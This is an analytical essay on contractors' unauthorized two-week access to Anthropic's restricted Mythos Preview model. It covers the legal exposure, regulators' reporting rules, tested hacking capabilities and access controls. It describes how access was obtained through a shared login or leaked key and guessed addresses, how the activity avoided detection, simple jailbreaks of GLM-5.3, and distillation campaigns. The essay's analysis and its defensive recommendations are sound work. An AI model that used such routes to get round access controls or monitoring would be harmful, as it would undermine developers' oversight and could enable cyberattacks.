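Anthropic's August finding makes prosecution much easier, because a system that requires a key has a technical barrier, and using a key issued to someone else is a lot like using a stolen password. The defense would have to focus on how the contractors got the key. If the data collection platform displayed it to everyone who worked there, the contractors could argue that the vendor had in effect given it to them. That argument mostly fails if they had to get around some protection to see the key, and Anthropic has not published enough detail to show whether they did.

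Prosecutors would also have to show that the access was intentional. The worker has made that easier by telling Bloomberg that the group chose harmless tasks partly to avoid detection, which suggests its members knew they didn't have permission.

### Did the others use the worker's credentials?

The closest precedent on shared logins is the second *United States v. Nosal* decision, from 2016. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, issued it, so it would bind a trial court in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based. After David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry, the firm revoked his access to its computers. Former colleagues working with him had also lost their access, but they logged in with the password of his former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to it. Two of the three judges held that this was access without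 authorization because the assistant could not grant permission that the company had taken away.

Unlike Nosal, who had permission and lost it, the other members of the Discord group never had permission, so their legal position looks weaker than his in that respect. If they used the worker's login or a copied key, a prosecutor would argue that only Anthropic or the vendor could authorize their access.

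A defense lawyer would reply that the *Nosal* majority relied heavily on Korn/Ferry having explicitly revoked David Nosal's access. The dissenting judge, Stephen Reinhardt, feared that the ruling would make criminals of people who share passwords with family and friends, and the majority answered that the case was not about that. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided the same month, the Ninth Circuit found that Power Ventures could at first rely on the permission of Facebook users who let it into their accounts, and that it broke the law only by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Nobody is known to have warned the Discord members before Anthropic cut off their access.

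This defense is not very strong, because Facebook's users were letting someone into their own accounts, whereas the worker's account was for a job, on a system that held confidential models. It would be even weaker if the key was stolen, because the worker would have had no valid permission to share.

It also matters whether the members sent requests themselves. If the worker typed their prompts and showed them the answers, the members may never have accessed Anthropic's computers in the legal sense. Prosecutors would then have to rely on laws against conspiracy or helping someone else commit a crime.

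### Is it illegal to guess an address?

The group's guess at the model's location resembles the method used in the case of Andrew Auernheimer. In 2010, AT&T's website revealed an iPad owner's email address to anyone who requested a web address containing that iPad's identification number. Auernheimer's associate, Daniel Spitler, wrote a program that tried one number after another and collected about 114,000 email addresses. Auernheimer passed them to the news site Gawker. A federal jury in New Jersey convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

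In 2014 the Third Circuit vacated the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Neither the men nor the servers were in New Jersey at the time. So the court never decided whether guessing the addresses was a crime under the CFAA. But in a footnote about New Jersey's computer crime law, it noted that the evidence didn't show the men had got past a password or any other barrier in the code.

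*Auernheimer* is therefore not a precedent for either side. It also differs from the April case on the most important fact: AT&T's site responded to requests from anyone, while Mythos Preview required a valid credential. Guessing the model's location was probably not illegal in itself. Whether the group broke the law depends on what it did after finding the location and whose credentials it used.

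### Penalties, contracts and other countries' laws

A basic violation of section 1030(a)(2) is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in prison. It can become a felony, punishable by up to five years, if the offender acted for private financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. A separate provision on computer fraud exempts a person who gains only the use of a computer, if that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year.

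At the price Anthropic set for Project Glasswing participants, $5,000 buys 40 million output tokens. Building a few simple websites takes far fewer, though several people running the model as a coding agent for two weeks might use that many. A prosecutor could also argue that early access to a secret model was worth more than the list price.

The worker may also have broken a contract. Companies that handle confidential models normally make contractors agree to use them only for assigned work and to keep them secret. If the worker signed such an agreement, sharing Mythos Preview with friends was almost certainly a breach, whether or not it violated the CFAA. The vendor could then have ended the contract or sued for damages, but a breach of contract is not in itself a crime.

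Anthropic could also sue under the CFAA if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, which would be easy to show because the cost of investigating counts. Anthropic has two years from discovering the damage to file, or until about April 2028, and federal prosecutors generally have five years. No charge or lawsuit over the access is publicly known. This is weak evidence that no crime occurred, because prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed and Anthropic would have to reveal more about its vendors if it sued.

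If any members live outside the United States, they may face a stricter law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it an offense to knowingly seek unauthorized access to any program or data. In a 1999 case, the House of Lords held that an American Express employee's permission to view some customer accounts didn't cover others that the same system let her open. An English court could easily apply that reasoning to a worker who had permission to use some models and opened another.

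### Who had to report what, and when?

None of this required Anthropic to tell a regulator. Any duty to report depended on newer laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. California has SB 53, whose enacted text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York has the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026. The EU has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, whose security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

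| Rules | Did they apply in April 2026? | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, from 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No, they start on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risks |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

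Ordinary data-breach laws don't seem to have applied either. They generally protect personal information, and Anthropic said nobody had reached customer data.

### California

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to, or modification or copying of, a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
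- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The April access fits none of them. The group used a hosted model, and Anthropic found that nobody had taken the weights. A lawyer could argue that sending prompts is a form of access to the weights, since the weights produce the answers, but the statute defines a weight as a numerical parameter, and the group never saw those. Even if a court accepted that argument, the statute would still require a death or injury. Anthropic did lose control over who was using the model, but again nobody is known to have been hurt. Nothing suggests that the model deceived anyone.

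A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even a hack that destructive might not qualify, because the part of the definition about cyberattacks covers a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If someone had directed Mythos Preview step by step through an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that the statute didn't require a report because a human was in charge.

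The state knew about the access by 28 April, when the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center published a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). The bulletin cites press reports that three people had gained unauthorized access, where Bloomberg had reported a "handful". It adds that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other concerns about access control. It concludes that vendor portals and preview environments are "part of the risk picture" when companies share such models. The bulletin isn't fully reliable, since it dates the model's release to 14 April, a week late.

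The bulletin doesn't mention a report from Anthropic under SB 53. Anthropic could have filed one without it becoming public, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but its figures will be anonymized and combined.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and whether Anthropic broke this rule is more debatable. Its February risk report could have violated the rule by overlooking the contractors' platforms. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic itself later corrected the report, which suggests good faith, but a regulator could question whether the omission was reasonable.

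### New York

New York's amended law has the same four-part definition as California's, so Anthropic would not have had to report the April access even if the law had been in force. The original version could have required a report.

That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), lists "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls among the events that developers must report. It lists theft of the weights separately, so "unauthorized use" clearly covers people who only send prompts. Either event counts only if it provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

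A lawyer for the state could have argued that the April access met this condition, because Anthropic had withheld the model as too dangerous for the public and then failed for two weeks to notice that outsiders were using it. Anthropic could have replied that a few people using the model to build websites showed only poor access control. It could also have pointed out that the original definition of critical harm, like California's, covers a model's crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human intervention. The state's argument seems reasonable but not clearly right.

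According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, around 19 March 2026. The legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026) dates the amendment to 27 March, just eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Without the amendment, Anthropic would have had to decide within about three days of the tip whether to notify the state, and could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million if it wrongly chose not to. The amendment reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million.

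### The European Union

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. No such harm is known to have resulted from the April access.

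The code of practice provides a slightly stronger argument for a duty to report. Developers who sign it agree to report "a serious cybersecurity breach" within five days, and the examples it lists, theft of weights and cyberattacks, are not exhaustive. Contractors stealing a key and using a restricted model for two weeks could arguably qualify. But the deadline applies when the model's involvement led to the breach, and in April the breach led to the use of the model. The code also gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty to report.

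The access might instead have been what the code calls a near miss, a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Near misses don't need a separate report, but if one undermines a developer's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer may have to update its report to the AI Office on those risks.

The duty to protect the model is a bigger problem for Anthropic. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act lists unauthorized access separately from model theft, and the code requires developers to plan for threats from insiders as well as outside attackers. A regulator could therefore ask whether the vendors' security was adequate, even though nobody took the weights. A single breach doesn't prove inadequate security, but it would be awkward for Anthropic to explain why the access went unnoticed for two weeks.

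It is less certain that EU law covered Mythos Preview at all. On 17 April the Commission said that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, but that the company had committed to the code of practice (RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). Its spokesperson Regnier said the code required Anthropic to address risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*). CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes that the Act covers models sold in the EU and AI output used there. CMS found it unclear whether the Act would cover a model blocked in the EU but used to hack European systems, and the Discord group isn't known to have used Mythos Preview that way.

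The Commission also had no power to fine Anthropic in April. Its AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anthropic would presumably argue that the Commission can't punish a lapse that ended more than three months before enforcement began. The Commission could answer that Anthropic already had a duty to protect the model and only the penalty was new, but courts are usually reluctant to apply penalties retroactively.

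## How much danger did the access create?

The access seems to have done little or no harm, but mainly because of who got in and what they chose to do. Independent tests confirm that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building exploits. In the same two weeks, a skilled attacker could have built working exploits for flaws that nobody had fixed yet. But the group never had a copy of the model, so after Anthropic cut off its access, the group had only the answers it had already received. A government could have got in the same way, but no public evidence shows that China or any other government did.

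### What independent testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April in two ways, one of which was a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves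 industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network rather than in the control systems.

Both simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no security staff responding to attacks and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

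The April scores may understate the capabilities of the model the Discord group accessed. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one that Project Glasswing participants received on 7 April, although *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes the model as having improved since its launch. If Epoch AI is right, the partners had the stronger model from the first day, and the group may have had it too, depending on which version the vendor environment offered.

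In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on the model's hacking skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty range is wide, from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead.

The gap was larger on some individual tests. ExploitBench tests how well models can attack 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. According to the forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos Preview reached the most severe level of attack on 16 to 18 of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

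Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had just received large usage credits to search for flaws, so the increase may not reflect a breakthrough in the model's ability. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding.

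The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got little from Mythos Preview. It reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in code that other AI tools had already scanned. The forum essay replies that curl is an unusually well-checked program with few ways for an attacker to get in, and that Mozilla credited the model with 271 of the Firefox flaws it fixed in April. Each result could be typical of its kind of software.

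Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* also reports a weak result for Mythos. On one type of website flaw, which lets users open records that belong to someone else, Mythos found fewer of the known cases than most of the 17 setups in the comparison. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, cautions that it scored Mythos by a different method from the others. It also tested Mythos inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

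### Could cheaper models do the same?

The most widely cited sceptical test came from Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested eight small or cheap models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found the flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system.

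That flaw is 17 years old and fairly simple. FreeBSD's file-sharing code copies data from an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking the length. A message can carry up to 400 bytes, so up to 304 bytes can overwrite memory that controls what the computer does next.

Fort helped the models a lot by giving them only the function that contained the flaw and explaining where its data came from. For the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on numbers wrapping around to zero, the prompt included an instruction to consider wraparound. Even so, only one of the eight models worked out the whole flaw, and one classified the code as secure.

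Fort also ran six models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one model correctly found no flaw in all three runs, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that reports flaws in safe code is much less useful for searching millions of lines, because someone has to check every report.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) repeated the exercise with less help, giving each of five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight tries at every task. Fort then answered the main objection with a second test in *System Over Model*, using a simple scanner that shows a cheap model every file in a program, one at a time.

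| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The flawed function, background on it and, for OpenBSD, a hint | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep, single function | The flawed function | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found it every time; the two open models were less reliable | Mostly partial answers; Gemini missed it every time |
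| Semgrep, whole file | The whole file and a request to find the vulnerability | GPT-5.4 partly explained it in 2 of 8 tries; no other model made it the main finding | 1 partial answer in 40 tries |
| Fort, second test | The whole file, notes written by a model, and prompts tuned for memory errors | Each of 6 models found it in at least 1 of 3 runs | No result given |

The second test is much better evidence than the first, because nobody pointed the models to the right function. Fort also ran the scanner on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. It produced hundreds of possible flaws, and people and stronger AI tools reviewed the top 30 to 40. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers had already confirmed some by the time Fort published. The experiments cost under $100 in total.

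Public models also did fairly well in another test. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and another in the encryption library Botan. Only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, and both models only partly reproduced two others.

So by April, anyone could already find serious flaws with a public model and a well-designed search. But none of these tests shows that cheap models could build attacks that exploit them. The FreeBSD exploit needs more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but only about 304 fit in the overflow. Mythos Preview solved this by splitting the attack across 15 messages. When Fort described the problem to the cheap models, none proposed that solution. Some suggested others, but Fort didn't test them and accepts that Mythos is better at this kind of engineering.

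Access to Mythos Preview, then, mainly offered the Discord group a better way to build exploits. The model also raised fewer false alarms than older models, which matters to a small group that can't check hundreds of reports.

### Using a hosted model and stealing one

Anthropic could log and limit the group's requests and cut off its access, but it could have done none of this with a stolen copy of the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, automatic filters and bans depend on the developer controlling access to the model. People with the weights can pass on copies that nobody can recall, and can often reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI was describing models whose developers publish the weights, but the same applies to stolen weights.

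A thief would still need a large and expensive set of chips to run Mythos, which has about 8 trillion parameters according to industry estimates in the Financial Times. A government could manage that, but the Discord group almost certainly couldn't have. Hosted access was easier for hobbyists in this respect, because someone else supplied the computers.

In April, the ability to cut people off was the only safeguard that clearly worked, and it worked only after an outside tip. The logs may still have been useful afterwards. If they showed that someone had found a serious flaw, Anthropic could have warned the software's maintainers. If someone had stolen the weights instead, Anthropic would have had no record of what the thief did with them.

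Cutting off access also doesn't erase any answers the model has already given. An exploit is a program, so it keeps working without the model until the maintainers fix the flaw and users install the update.

### What a skilled attacker could have gained in two weeks

An attacker could have used the model to look for new flaws in popular software. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, and its search of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, cost about $10,000, according to VentureBeat. The runs in a search can happen in parallel, so two weeks would have been enough for several searches if the key allowed that much use, but nobody has published the key's limits.

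It's unclear whether anyone would have noticed a search. Anthropic's human feedback platforms carried roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and if the key's traffic was mixed in with those, the number of requests might not have stood out. The search would have been easier to notice from its cost, and from the detectors for security work if they covered the vendors.

Attacking known flaws would have been quicker. Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and a capable model can work backwards from the fix to an attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes doing this with a later model, GLM-5.3, on six recent versions of Firefox. An attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords after a user simply visited a malicious web page. The work cost $1,000 in computing. Mythos Preview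 could probably have done something similar in April, since turning known flaws into exploits was its greatest strength.

The attacker could also have had the model attack a company's internal network on its own. The AISI results suggest that this might have worked on a small, poorly defended network, but the attacker would first have needed access to it. An attempt would have been cheap, at something like $425. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, and the list price of Mythos Preview was five times as high.

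Criminals have used stolen access to weaker models for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that people linked to the data theft group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from their victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks, slightly longer than the contractors had Mythos Preview. In that time they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity platform, among other things. The Claude models in Anthropic's cyberattack cases all belonged to the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines.

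A rival AI company might have been more interested in distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to pick up the same skills. This usually takes many answers. In one campaign against Opus 4.8, the Chinese developer Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts and passed 770,609 exchanges through its system in ten days. Anthropic has found that much smaller collections of answers can still help, so two weeks with a single key could have been useful to a rival. But heavy use of one key would have been easier to spot than the same traffic spread over hundreds of accounts.

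The model might have refused some of these requests. Cloudflare, which tested it through Project Glasswing, found that it sometimes refused legitimate security work, even though that version lacked the extra safeguards of public models. Inconsistent refusals would slow an attacker, but a patient one could rephrase the request and try again.

Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, asks readers to imagine that the next people to get in are criminals. The article wrongly dates the access to February, but the worry is reasonable because no known feature of the vendor's system would have blocked dishonest contractors while admitting curious ones.

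### Had China already got in?

David Lindner of Contrast Security went further than Schappert, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get access, "it's already been breached by China". John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, similarly asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian spies didn't have access too.

The idea is that a professional spy agency can do anything amateurs can do, and do it better. Lindner's conclusion follows only if China wanted the model, tried to get it within days of the announcement, and had a route at least as easy as the group's. China must also have used that route, and Anthropic must have either failed to notice or told no one.

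According to the New York Times, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos at a conference in Singapore in April, and the company refused. US officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly directed the request, while the Chinese embassy denied any connection. The request is good evidence that China was interested in the model, but only weak evidence that it had no access. A government that already had the model would have had less reason to ask for it, but it might have asked anyway, because approved access would be more reliable than a stolen key or because the people asking didn't know that its spies already had access.

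The argument is weakest on how the group gained access. The Discord group got in because one of its members was a contractor, not because it was good at hacking. A foreign spy agency with better hackers but no such insider would not have had the same way in.

On the other hand, insiders were not hard to find. A spy agency could have bribed one of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms or got its own person hired. It isn't known how many of the 50,000 worked on the platform whose flaw exposed the key. Lindner's argument was about the thousands of employees at companies in Project Glasswing, but it applies at least as well to the contractors. It makes a Chinese breach plausible but doesn't show that one happened.

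The best public source for signs of misuse is Anthropic's September misuse report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including Russian espionage and large copying campaigns by Chinese companies. According to its introduction, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation.

The exception probably wasn't Mythos Preview. Later in the report, Anthropic writes that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It also says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, the public version with more safeguards, and gave up because the safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which would have been an odd choice if they already had a stock of Mythos Preview's answers about hacking. We can infer little from this about Chinese spies,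 who might not share such material with a company.

The report is only partly reassuring because it covers a selection of cases, which Anthropic calls its most notable and novel. A Chinese breach of Mythos Preview would certainly be notable, so its absence suggests that Anthropic either knew of none or had a reason not to disclose it, such as a continuing investigation. But the report also omits the contractors' access in April, which Anthropic had confirmed a month before the report, so it isn't a complete list of people who used the model without permission. It also can't include anyone Anthropic failed to detect.

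Officials in Washington reportedly suspected in June that a group linked to China had used Mythos, but they probably meant SK Telecom, which had Anthropic's approval. The public evidence does not support Lindner's "already".

### Gruber's dilemma

Gruber also combined the two most common criticisms of Anthropic into an argument that the company looks bad either way. He argues on Daring Fireball that if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, letting a Discord group use it was "a colossal screw up", and that if the access was no big deal, Anthropic was wrong about the danger.

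The harmless outcome of this access can't show that Anthropic exaggerated the model's danger. Anthropic feared that attackers everywhere would have such a model before defenders were ready. A handful of people using it for two weeks creates a much smaller risk, even if the model is exactly as dangerous as Anthropic said. If the worker told the truth, the group also never tried the ability that worried Anthropic.

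The independent tests are a better guide to that, and they partly support both sides. Anthropic was right that the model was much better at building exploits. But some of the excitement was about finding old flaws, which cheaper models could often do as well. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called the announcement marketing hype, but he relied mainly on Fort's first test, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that he advises Fort's company.

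Gruber's first criticism is stronger than his second. Anthropic protected the model mainly by restricting who could use it, and that restriction failed on the first day. The failure was serious even though the result was mild, because Anthropic had no control over which contractors found the flaw.

"Colossal" is still too strong, because the contractors did not copy the model's weights. If they had, closing the route would have achieved almost nothing, and the danger would have lasted until publicly downloadable models caught up.

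### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the first freely downloadable model that came close to it. Tom Uren was premature in arguing in June that the debate about restricting Mythos Preview was already over because downloadable models had caught up (Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). In July, AISI found that the best downloadable model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and warned that the result did not predict whether downloadable models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

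Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits if people think its rival's free model is dangerous, but the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues independently shows that GLM-5.3 can build serious attacks.

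It is less clear that GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview. In the October Epoch AI study *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from October gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared, but counting back from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced.

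The closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards turned off took over a better-defended network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, that network had no weaknesses planted by the testers.

An attacker with the group's access in April would therefore have had a lead of at least four months over people relying on free models. Those months would have been valuable, because almost none of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were repaired when the access began. The wider danger came later, with a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October that *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. No public report traces any of that wave to the Discord group, and by then an attacker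 could simply download GLM-5.3.

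## What would keep a restricted model restricted?

No single control would have reliably kept outsiders away from Claude Mythos Preview in April. If Anthropic had limited each account to the models granted to it by name, an ordinary evaluation login would not have opened Mythos Preview. Tying credentials to particular people and devices would have stopped most sharing, but an evaluator with permission to use the model could still have shown it to friends. Restricted release is better at delaying access than at preventing it, so its value depends on how much defenders fix in the meantime. By 2 November, open-source maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

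### Permission for each model

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that accounts start with no rights and receive each one explicitly. If an administrator forgets to grant a right, a legitimate user gets locked out and reports the problem. If accounts can instead open anything that nobody has blocked, a forgotten block lets in an intruder, who has no reason to report it.

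If access had been denied by default, Mythos Preview would have been unavailable in the vendor environment on launch day until someone added it for named evaluators. That would have stopped the worker's login, if the worker described the method accurately. Anthropic's August finding that contractors had obtained a key makes this less certain, because the rule would then have helped only if it also applied to keys, so that a key issued for one set of models would not work for a newer one.

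Anthropic now applies something close to this rule to customers who want its models with fewer blocks on hacking. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approval alone doesn't turn on access for most organizations. On Anthropic's own developer service, an administrator has to pick a workspace other than the default, add only the people who need access, and turn it on there. In the higher tiers, an organization that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra people.

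The burden of these rules is mostly administrative. The first question in the program's FAQ is about a user who has approval but is still blocked. It is not public whether Anthropic now applies the same rules to its evaluation contractors.

### Names that need not be secret

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. A model's name and address will become known anyway, and Amazon publishes both for Mythos Preview.

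In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), however, the security adviser Jeff Brown partly blames "predictable URL conventions" and recommends protecting web addresses as rigorously as keys. Checking who can reach an address is sensible, but disguising it would have achieved little. A random name might have held up the group for days or weeks, until someone at the vendor shared it, and evaluators would have been more likely to mistype it. The better reason to hide names is commercial, because they reveal what a company is about to launch.

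### Credentials tied to a person and a device

Anyone with a copy of an ordinary API key can use it, but a login that also requires a physical security key or a registered laptop is much harder to share. If Anthropic had required such a login for Mythos Preview, an API key copied from the data collection platform would not have worked on a contractor's own computer.

Shorter-lived keys are a weaker version of the same idea. Anthropic's program requires keys in its lowest tier to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that tier will stop accepting keys. Software will instead have to prove its identity to a trusted service to get a temporary credential. A seven-day limit in April could have halved the two weeks of access, but only if the contractors had been unable to get a new key from the flawed platform.

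These measures don't stop a person with permission from typing in a friend's prompts or sharing a screen, but they would have made the group's access slower and more dependent on the worker.

Providing laptops to a large, temporary workforce is also expensive. If each laptop cost $500, for example, equipping the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms would cost $25 million. Most of them did not need Mythos Preview, so the obvious way to save money is to keep the restricted model off those platforms.

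### Separate systems for evaluation contractors

Summer Fowler, another adviser quoted by IANS, recommends "tight vendor segmentation", which means isolating each outside company's systems from everything that company doesn't need. Anthropic could have given the evaluators assigned to Mythos Preview a separate platform with its own accounts and keys. A flaw in the ordinary data collection platform would then have exposed only the models available there.

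I think this control would have done the most to limit the damage in April, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the particular flaw. It would not have protected against a similar flaw in the separate platform, but far fewer people could have found that flaw.

A vendor's evaluators should have to pass a check for each resource and each session, even on a separate platform built for them. NIST's 2020 guidance on zero trust, an approach in which no user or device is trusted merely for being inside a network, recommends granting access this way.

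The main drawback is that Anthropic would have to build and maintain a second platform. It would also have to supply older models there, because evaluators often compare a new model with older ones. A small pool of vetted evaluators would also find fewer of the model's faults before launch than a large one.

### Removing access promptly

If the worker's job had already ended by April, a permission with an expiry date would have stopped that login without anyone having to remember to revoke it. Brown recommends regular access reviews and proper offboarding of contractors, but a monthly review could easily have missed a two-week episode.

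Expiry dates wouldn't have helped against a current worker. A copied key can also keep working after the account is closed, unless the system ties the key to the account. The burden of expiry dates falls mainly on people whose access ends in the middle of a project.

Anthropic could remove access quickly once it knew about the problem, as its 90-minute response in April showed. It is harder to remove access only from the people who shouldn't have it. When the export order came in June, Anthropic turned off two models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

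### Watching users as well as prompts

A detector that looks for harmful requests won't flag people who ask for simple websites. The group would have been easier to catch by comparing the accounts using Mythos Preview each day with the list of evaluators assigned to it, because an unassigned account would have stood out however harmless its prompts were. This check takes little effort, but it only works if the records identify individual users.

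Fowler asks for logs that record "not just who got in, but what model they touched and why". Logging the "why" is harder because it requires a record of each evaluator's task. Jake Williams, also of IANS, takes the missed access as a sign that Anthropic didn't really believe its own warnings. If the model were as dangerous as the marketing implied, he argues, "not having world class anomaly detection would be wildly irresponsible." He concludes that Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

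The first part of Williams's criticism is fair, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Companies often do a poor job of guarding things they sincerely consider dangerous, and independent tests later confirmed that the model was skilled at building exploits.

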